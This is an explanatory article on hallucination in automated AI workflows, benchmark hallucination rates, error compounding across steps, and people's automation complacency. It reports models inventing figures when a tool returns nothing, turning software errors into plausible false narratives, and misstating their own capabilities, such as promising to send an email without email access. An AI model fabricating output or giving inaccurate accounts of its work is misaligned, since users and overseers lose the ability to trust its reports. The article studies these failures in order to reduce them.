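# Hallucination in automated AI workflows and people's over-trust in AI output

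## What do hallucination, automated workflow and automation complacency mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text that reads well whether or not it is true. When a model presents something false as fact, researchers call the output a hallucination. Companies now chain models together, so that one model reads a document, others work on the results, and a person sees only the end product. A false statement from early in the chain can reach that person inside a finished document. Research on automation in settings such as cockpits and hospitals suggests that the person may not look for it.

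One example can carry all the definitions. A firm automates a task in four steps: a model extracts figures from a listed company's annual filing, computes the changes since the year before, writes a report and reviews that report. A manager then signs it off. Suppose revenue in the filing is $81.8 billion, up from $78.0 billion, which is growth of 4.9%. At the extraction step the model returns $94.2 billion instead. Everything after that is competent work on a wrong number. Growth comes out at 20.8%, the report describes an exceptional year, and the review finds that the text agrees with the extracted figures. (The mismatched pair of revenue figures is a sample hallucination in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025); the rest is hypothetical.)

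### What counts as a hallucination

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as factual. Work with documents needs a more precise definition. Here, a hallucination is model output stated as fact that the source given to the model does not support or, if there is no source, that is false. A model that copies a company's misprinted revenue figure from the source has therefore not hallucinated, even though the figure is wrong.

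The emphasis on a source goes back to the word's origins. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even a true one. Researchers later settled on a standard distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the $94.2 billion figure does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that nobody could verify from the source, such as a customer retention rate of 93% when the filing gives no retention rate. That rate may still be right, because extrinsic hallucinations can often contain accurate information from outside the source, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*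 (2025). But the manager cannot confirm it from the filing, so it is not grounded. Output is grounded when the source it cites, or the source the model received, supports it.

Chatbots complicated this vocabulary because people usually ask them questions without supplying a source document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how the makers of the HalluLens benchmark redefined "extrinsic" to mean unsupported by the training data that a model should have encountered. Two tests for extrinsic hallucinations can therefore measure different things.

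In the financial questions used in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, about 35% of the hallucinations were wrong numbers. Another 25% swapped one person or entity for another, 25% reversed what the source said (for example, saying revenue increased when it had decreased), and 15% introduced something the evidence never mentioned. These percentages describe the hallucinations in one dataset and don't measure how often models hallucinate. Most of these errors distorted information that was in the evidence, so a wrong figure, for example, appeared where a reader would expect a figure.

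### Errors of other kinds

Several faults in the filing example look much the same to the manager and have different causes.

| Fault | In the filing example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the source | Revenue of $94.2 billion instead of $81.8 billion | Yes |
| Adding what the source does not support | A 93% retention rate that is nowhere in the filing | Yes, even if true |
| Arithmetic slip | Growth of 4.6%, because the model divided by this year's revenue instead of last year's | No |
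| Omission | No mention of a large lawsuit that the filing discloses | No |
| Failed tool call | A search for the filing comes back empty | No, unless the model fills the gap |

Taxonomies built for company filings make similar distinctions. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about filings with the US securities regulator, classes a fabricated number as a hallucination if it contradicts the evidence or is absent from it. *FinSAgent* (2026) keeps a separate group for finance-specific mistakes: rounding, confusing millions with billions, using data from the wrong fiscal period, and applying the wrong formula to correct data. The separation matters because the errors need different remedies, and a calculator would correct the 4.6% figure but not the $94.2 billion one.

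The boundary between hallucination and other errors is less clear than it looks in the table. Someone who has only the finished report, without the intermediate results, can't tell whether a growth rate that the filing does not support was miscalculated or invented. Some researchers also define hallucination much more broadly. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a study of multi-step industrial maintenance tasks, counted a step as hallucinated if it was inconsistent with the evidence from earlier steps, the task's instructions or the role of the model performing it. This definition includes faulty logic and skipped steps. Skipped, reordered or falsely completed steps made up 38.5% of the hallucinations identified, so a narrower definition would have given a very different count. A sensible way to separate hallucinations from skipped steps is to look at what the model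 claims. A workflow that never opens the filing during review has skipped a check, and the model hallucinates if it then writes that it compared every figure with the filing.

Failed tool calls need the most care when deciding what counts as hallucination. A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a search engine or a database, and it can fail without any sign of failure. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent near-identical queries to a commercial people-search service. A query for the job level "vp" returned 28,417 records, while the same query with "vice_president" returned none, and both responses carried the standard code for success. Li and colleagues insist that this is not hallucination, because the model's request was reasonable and the service's response was misleading. But the model may then hallucinate in its answer. In 94 runs that ended on an empty result,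 models told the user in 41% of cases that no such records existed, which was false but consistent with the tool's result. In 12% they made up a figure. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without indicating that the number had not come from the database.

Badave and colleagues give an industrial example of the same kind. A tool for detecting anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned an empty output, and the next model in the chain reported anomalies. If the model had reported that the tool had failed, that would not have counted as an error.

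### Why a false figure raises no software error

A program stops with an error when something breaks a rule it can check, such as when a file is missing or a word appears where a number belongs. The figure of $94.2 billion breaks no such rule. It is a number in the right currency, its size is believable for a company that took in $78.0 billion the year before, and the growth formula works on it. Only a comparison with the filing would expose the error, and the workflow makes that comparison only if someone has built it in. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes similar errors in database work. A query can run without an error message but group the records by the wrong key, or a model can output an explanation that trial accounts were excluded when the query it ran included them.

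A language model's fluency makes the problem worse because the model can turn even a real software error into prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu ran continuously. In one, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages where the next step expected notes. The model at that step, instructed to look for themes, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), which went out to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents, partly because Wu collected only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time. The incidents also all come from one system, so the case shows how this kind of failure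 can happen but not how common it is.

### Workflows and agents

The filing example is a workflow in the strict sense. The task is split into steps, a model does several of them, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. The designers fixed the order in advance. An agent, by contrast, chooses its own next steps. Given the same filing, a search tool and an instruction to report on the company's year, it would decide which figures to extract, whether to recompute them and when to stop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand directs the process, from agents, in which the model does.

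Errors are easier to catch when the order of steps is fixed, because the designer knows where each intermediate result will appear and can put a gate there, a check that runs before the next step uses the output. In the example, a short program between extraction and computation could confirm that every extracted figure occurs in the filing. It would stop the $94.2 billion figure but let through a real figure taken from the wrong row. An agent's route varies between runs, so there may be no obvious place for a gate. Anthropic also warns that autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for compounding errors.

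Real systems mix the two. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line, where the overall flow is set in advance but skilled workers make decisions at their own stations. Any of the four steps in the filing example could be an agent.

### Complacency, bias and reliance

The manager is a human in the loop, someone who reviews and approves an automated system's work before it takes effect. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that in safety-critical work, a record that a person accepted something, such as a signature, does not by itself prove it correct.

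Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. A manager who has found no mistakes in the last thirty reports and has three more to read today might sign one without opening the filing. That is complacent if investors will act on the report, but perhaps sensible if nobody will. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people using imperfect decision-support systems are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending.

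Automation bias means following automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so adopting the system's errors. Suppose the manager remembers from the news that revenue was about $80 billion and pauses at $94.2 billion, but then reads in the review step's note that all figures agree and accepts the number. The manager was paying attention but relied on the note instead of checking the filing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each. The term is also used loosely. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define automation bias as relying on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny, which would also cover complacency.

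Automation bias produces two sorts of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it: the review raises no objection to $94.2 billion, and neither does the manager. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice: the draft has the correct $81.8 billion, the review marks it as a mistake, and the manager changes it. (A report that leaves out a lawsuit also contains an omission, but that is the model's fault. An error of omission in this sense always belongs to the person checking.)

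*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that produced both, using software that alerts prescribers to dangerous orders. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a mistake, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no alert function. They also acted on false alerts.

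Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, as when a manager who was once misled by AI has an analyst redo a sound report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the older terms misuse and disuse, and traces disuse largely to false alarms. Over-reliance describes an outcome and complacency describes conduct, so either can occur without the other. A manager who signs a correct report unread has been careless but has not over-relied, while one who checks for an hour and is still fooled has over-relied without being complacent. The user can also be an AI system. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether a language model looking for security holes in software relies too heavily on an analysis tool's assurances. The review step in the filing example could also rely too heavily on the extracted figures.

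### How many errors reach the user

The number of errors that reach the user depends on how often the model errs, what later steps do to each error, and how often someone or something catches it. As a rough formula,

escaped errors = N × m × (1 − d)

where N is the number of errors the model makes, m is the average number of false statements that each one has become by the final draft, and d is the detection rate, the share of those statements that the checks catch and someone then corrects. If later steps repair most errors, m falls below 1. In the filing example a single wrong figure became three false statements (the revenue, the growth rate and the exceptional year), so m was 3. A gate halfway through complicates the sum, since an error that stops there never gets the chance to multiply.

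Wu arrived at a similar division by analyzing failures after they happened. Nearly every incident had a trigger that started it, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it from the people in charge. Wu considers it cosmetic to fix only the trigger, because another malformed character will always turn up.

The three quantities also affect one another. Suppose the model makes 10 errors in 100 reports, each error becomes 1.5 false statements on average, and the checks catch 60% of those statements, so six reach the user. If a better model halves the errors to 5, but the manager reads less closely because they now rarely find mistakes, and detection drops to 20%, six false statements still reach the user.

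## How often do current models make things up?

The number of errors a workflow starts with depends on how often its models hallucinate, and there is no single figure for that. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), measured a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.2% for the previous version in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. The two rates can't be compared directly because the tests use different questions and count different things.

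Most published hallucination rates come from four kinds of test. In three of them, models answer factual questions from memory, work from a document supplied by the tester, or answer using web search. In the fourth, developers check samples of users' conversations with their products.

### Facts from memory

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test of whether a model knows a fact and, if not, whether it abstains. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and the model cannot search the web. Each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

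incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. A rate of 59% therefore means that on the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and mostly abstained on the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Date |
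|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | Late 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 2026 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis published the October rates with its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figure for Carbon at medium effort comes from the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Carbon's two rates differ almost threefold, so a rate is hard to use without knowing the effort setting.

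Suppose two models each face 100 questions, with assumed accuracies and no partly correct answers. The first model gets 60 right and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It therefore answers 59% of the other 40 questions wrongly (23.6, or about 24) and abstains on about 16. Of the answers it offers, 28% are false. The second model gets only 50 right but has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives 2 wrong answers and abstains on 48 questions. About 4% of the answers it offers are false.

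The first model would win a quiz, but the second may be the better choice in a workflow. Software can recognize an abstention and send the question to a search tool or a person, while a wrong answer passes to the next step looking like any other answer. If each abstention counts as one unit of harm, for the time somebody spends on it, and each wrong answer counts as *w* units, the first model's total is about 16 + 24*w* and the second's is 48 + 2*w*. The second model does less harm once a wrong answer is roughly one and a half times as harmful as an abstention. A false revenue figure in a signed report is surely worse than that, though a bad suggestion in a brainstorming session may not be.

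The same arithmetic can give even the most knowledgeable model a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads the current leaderboard with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Dividing those 12 by the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to Astra's, although only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

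A low rate can also mislead, by making a model look more reliable than it is. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. In an earlier snapshot, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. Neither result makes the model an authority on law or medicine. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, so a buyer also needs to know its accuracy.

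Other tests of recall also report a hallucination rate but calculate it with a different denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the rates are 26% and 75%. The AA-Omniscience formula would give 33% and 99%, and counting only the questions each model answered would give 54% and 76%. All three calculations are valid, but a SimpleQA rate can't be compared directly with an AA-Omniscience rate.

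The choice of questions matters as much as the fraction. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. OpenAI also tested seven of its models from that period, again without web access, on LongFact and FActScore, which count false claims within long answers. Rates ranged from 0.8% to 9.6% on LongFact and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore. A long answer about a familiar subject contains many easy claims, whereas SimpleQA's makers chose its questions because models got them wrong.

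### Work from a supplied document

Models make things up much less often when they summarize a document that supplies the facts. The best-known ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells search software. Each model summarizes a set of documents, and a classifier flags summaries containing statements that the document does not support. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries flagged. According to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, the two models with the lowest rates in October 2025 were AntGroup's Finix S1-32B at 0.6% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%.

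Those figures are more than a year old, and newer models have replaced both. They also describe an easy version of the task. A summary can leave out confusing passages and still count as faithful, but a step that extracts 40 named figures from a filing can't leave any out. A model that summarizes faithfully is also not necessarily more capable in general. The same article reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash trailed o4-mini in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

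Testers have begun to check whole pieces of professional work for hallucinations. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, built a benchmark of 120 legal tasks from 24 areas of practice. In the version that Artificial Analysis now runs, judges compare each finished document with the task's sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This is closer to how a client would judge the work, since one invented clause can make a contract useless. But because the benchmark scores whole documents instead of sentences, a model will look worse here than on a count of individual claims, even if it writes equally well in both.

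### Web search and real conversations

The most informative figures for ordinary use come from developers, who can see what people ask. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second model with web access checked the responses for factual errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of all claims that contained an error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

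Error rates are much lower when counted per claim than per response. The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, made errors in 0.8% of claims, but that 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. A response contains many claims, and a user who acts on the whole response is exposed to errors in any of them. Someone choosing a model for a workflow should therefore check which rate a developer is quoting.

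Web access also affects hallucination rates. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and reports that GPT-5.2's rate fell when the model could browse. Aigazine's lower figures probably describe models with browsing. If so, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without the web and worse with it, so which of two models hallucinates less can depend on whether they can browse.

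OpenAI also sorted the prompts by subject, and GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing on had a rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. A rate that low fits the count by claim much better than the count by response. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, reports that search tools also helped on Google's benchmark of factual accuracy. Hacks/Hackers points out that Google both built the benchmark and has the leading model on it, though Google keeps some questions private to stop developers from tuning their models to them. Search also adds errors when a model misreads a page or relies on a bad one, which matters for products such as Google's AI Overviews.

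OpenAI grades its own models in these tests, using a grader that can make mistakes, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% at first, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. That is plausible, but Astra's whole rate is only a few points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI had published almost nothing about the test, not even how many items it contains.

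The 4.2% may measure how often Astra misstates its own capabilities rather than facts about the world. OpenAI lists the figure among its alignment results, and writes in the same announcement that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities. The two rates, 4.2% and 12.2%, differ by almost exactly that factor. If they come from that evaluation, a typical error is promising to send an email without having access to email. Such errors matter in a workflow, but a low rate of them doesn't show whether the model knows a company's revenue.

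Some internal tests are deliberately hard, which raises the measured error rate. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut factual error rates on internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, includes results for cases that users had flagged. If the 16.7% comes from such cases, it describes conversations that had already gone wrong once, and the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

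### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when models lack an answer, they guess rather than abstain because both training and testing reward guessing.

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that saw it only once has little to go on. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well will produce some false facts of this kind even under ideal conditions, at an expected rate close to the proportion of such facts that appear only once in the training data. The 2025 paper generalizes this result by relating writing statements to classifying them as true or false. A model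 that cannot reliably tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

Developers could later train that habit away by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. According to the second part of the argument, they often haven't because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has a more than 50% chance of being right. With a penalty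 of 9 points, the threshold is 90%.

The SimpleQA results fit this account. A leaderboard based only on accuracy would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%, although o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests won't fix the problem while established benchmarks keep rewarding guesses, so the makers of those benchmarks should change their scoring. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the same diagnosis but built a new test, AA-Omniscience. It also limited the argument to factual knowledge. In programming, an attempt that might fail can be worth making because the programmer can run the code to see if it works.

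One objection to penalizing wrong answers is that it treats every response as either an attempt or an abstention. A strict grader would mark "probably 1987, but check" the same as a flat "1987", even though the caveat is useful to the user. The objection matters less in a workflow, because the next step often passes on the year without the caveat.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model, testing an intervention meant to make ten small open models less ready to commit to an answer. As the strength of the intervention rose from 1 to 3, the rate of false commitments fell from 38% to 15% in Qwen 4B, but only from 43% to 41% in Gemma 4B. At extreme strengths, the benefit disappeared in Qwen 4B. The result suggests that in at least some models, readiness to answer is partly separate from the knowledge behind the answer, and that developers can adjust it. This is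 compatible with the incentive account, which explains why developers might have left models too ready to answer.

The results from late 2026 are harder to reconcile with a strong version of that account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete on the same leaderboards, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59%. Google also stayed competitive with a low rate. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its top effort setting, scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, whose hallucination rate was more than four times as high. Scoring rules may well encourage guessing, but developers evidently have room to decide how much guessing to accept.

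### From a benchmark to one step of a workflow

A benchmark rate is most useful for comparing models on a workflow step that resembles the test. AA-Omniscience resembles a step where the model has to recall a fact from memory, which a careful designer would avoid building. Extracting revenue from a filing is closer to the document tests. But a model that rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience may still be safer for extraction, because some filings will lack the figure it is told to extract. A designer should test this, since it is an inference from one kind of task to another.

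Strict instructions about output format can lead a model to invent an answer when it should abstain. OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about charts and checked whether models still tried to answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's researchers found that this was partly because some prompts made strict demands, such as "Only output an integer", and the model followed the format instead of abstaining. Workflow steps often make the same kind of demand because the next piece of software needs a number in a particular field. Designers can reduce the pressure to invent one by allowing "not found" as a valid entry.

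No benchmark gives the absolute number of errors to expect, because scores depend on which questions are asked. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could already answer, most models' net scores fell. It also found almost no difference between scores on its public and private questions across 86 models, which suggests that models had not simply memorized the published ones. The test therefore does measure recall, but on questions picked for their difficulty. A firm that asks mainly about large listed companies would see fewer errors than the leaderboard implies, and one that asks about obscure private companies might see more.

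A workflow also runs the same step repeatedly, and a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so it got the other 7.6% of questions wrong at least once. Some of those errors will be miscalculations rather than hallucinations, but either can put a wrong figure in a report.

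The most reliable way to estimate the error rate of a particular step is to check that step's output. If the firm compares 300 extracted figures with the filings and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that the sample resembles future filings. It would need about 3,000 figures without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. It would have to repeat the check after changing the model, the prompt or even the effort setting.

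## How do errors add up over many steps?

An error rate that looks harmless in a single step can ruin a long workflow. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps succeed with probability

*p*ⁿ

If each step in a workflow has a 95% chance of success, ten steps will all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Even at 99% per step, a hundred steps will all succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

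A model that gets each step right with probability *p* can complete *n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p* steps without error with probability *s*. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and at 99.9%, about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a small gain on a benchmark of short questions can mean a very large gain in the length of task a model can complete.

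Real workflows rarely meet the formula's assumptions. The formula treats errors as independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the odds of failure at the next. But in the filing example, a wrong revenue figure guarantees a wrong growth rate. The formula also treats every step as necessary, but a report with a clumsy section heading would still be usable. Finally, it doesn't account for later corrections, although an attentive reviewer might restore the correct $81.8 billion.

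A single average success rate can also mislead. Suppose a firm's filings each take ten steps. Half are so simple that no step ever fails, while in the other half each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is 95%, which would imply that all ten steps succeed in 60% of filings. The actual figure is 67%, because the failures are concentrated in the harder filings.

Checking each step can greatly reduce the errors that accumulate. If a check after each step catches 80% of errors and someone repairs them, a 5% error rate falls to 1%, and the chance that ten steps all end up correct rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The improvement also depends on successful repairs. If the check caught every error but only half of the repairs worked, the error rate would still be 2.5%, and the chance that all ten steps end up correct would be 0.78.

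The formula gives the same result whether checking happens after each step or all at once at the end, as long as it catches and repairs the same share of errors. The case for checking early depends on how an error affects later steps.

### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how much of a document 19 models preserved over a long series of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten possible editing tasks, and distractor files that cover the same topic but are irrelevant to the edits.

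Grading an edit usually requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of correct versions would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one environment, the model splits a nonprofit's accounting ledger into files by expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The model receives each instruction in a new session, so it has only the current files to work from. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

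After each round trip, a program compares the content of the returned document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. The score counts every kind of lost or altered content, so it is broader than a hallucination rate.

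The table compares the measured scores with what simple compounding would predict from the first round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content, and all 19 models lost about half. Every model in the table still scored higher than it would have if its loss in the first round trip had compounded. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content through the first round trip. At that rate, it would have scored about 56 after ten round trips (0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56), but it scored 71.5. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 58.7, but it would have scored about 5 if the loss had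 compounded.

These scores measure how much content was preserved, while the formula gives the probability of success, so a score of 71.5 doesn't mean that 71.5% of documents came back intact. Early scores also don't reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20.

Scores were lower for larger documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000 tokens. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. The effect of distractor files also grew with more interactions. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 after 20. A short trial with small documents and no distractor files would therefore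 lead a firm to overestimate how well the model performs on longer tasks.

When Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic harness, software that let them read and write files and run code, average scores fell by another 6 points. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often wrote out whole files again when they could have used code to change a few lines. GPT 4.1, which lost 9 points, edited with code alone about 10% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT 5.4. The models might score higher with a harness designed for the job.

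Python was the main exception, where 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, the threshold at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models also did relatively well with other highly structured material, and worse with ordinary prose and unusual formats.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warns against reading its scores as rates of task success. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools, but gives no figures for such systems. The warning is fair because few people would ask for twenty major rearrangements of a ledger without looking at it once. But a firm that automates its workflows may unintentionally set up something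 close to that.

### Rare, large failures

Most round trips leave a document almost unchanged and a few do great damage, although the average score falls a little with every edit. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points, account for about 80% of the total damage. Stronger models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their critical failures came later and less often.

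Critical failures also allow a fairer comparison with the formula, because their frequency is a probability. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If that rate had stayed constant, about 22% of runs would have completed all ten round trips without one, but 45% did. Variation between documents probably explains much of the difference, as with the easy and difficult filings. A run with no critical failure after several edits is likely to involve an easy document. The edits also repeat, and a model that has made one without a critical failure may well do so again.

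This pattern makes spot checks less reliable than they seem. A manager who inspected GPT 5.4's work after the first round trip would have found no critical failure in 86% of runs, but about half of those runs had one later. Checking a few steps at random does little better. If one of ten steps goes badly wrong and the manager compares the document before and after two of them, the chance of picking the bad step is 20%.

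Comparing the final document with the original is more likely to reveal errors, because most damage persists, but the comparison has to cover the whole document. The damage from weaker models was mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice from a missing section. The damage from the strongest models was mostly corruption, where the content was present but wrong. For example, a ledger with the right number of entries looks complete even if some of the amounts are wrong.

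Clustered errors also affect how a firm should estimate its error rate. A check of 300 extracted figures supports the confidence calculation given earlier only if errors occur independently. If the 300 figures come from ten filings and errors tend to cluster within a filing, the check is closer to ten independent tests than to 300. Checking a few figures from each of many filings would be better. Even then, the sample only estimates the error rate and does not correct errors in the reports outside it.

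### Newer models on longer chains

Newer models have replaced those in the DELEGATE-52 paper, and scores had been rising fast. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Current models would probably score higher. But other benchmarks suggest that long tasks remain a separate difficulty. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on complex document work, found that performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of a document over more steps. *WordEval* (2026), which tests edits in Microsoft Word, distinguishes between making one edit correctly and combining several reliably.

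The best evidence on recent models comes from programming. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent never receives the results.

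The ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests when given one at a time. At that rate, the formula gives a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row, and the agents got through 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking earlier work. They repaired some failures while working on later requests, so 51% of chains passed every test by the end, about 12 percentage points more. Individual results ranged from 39% of chains for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 53%.

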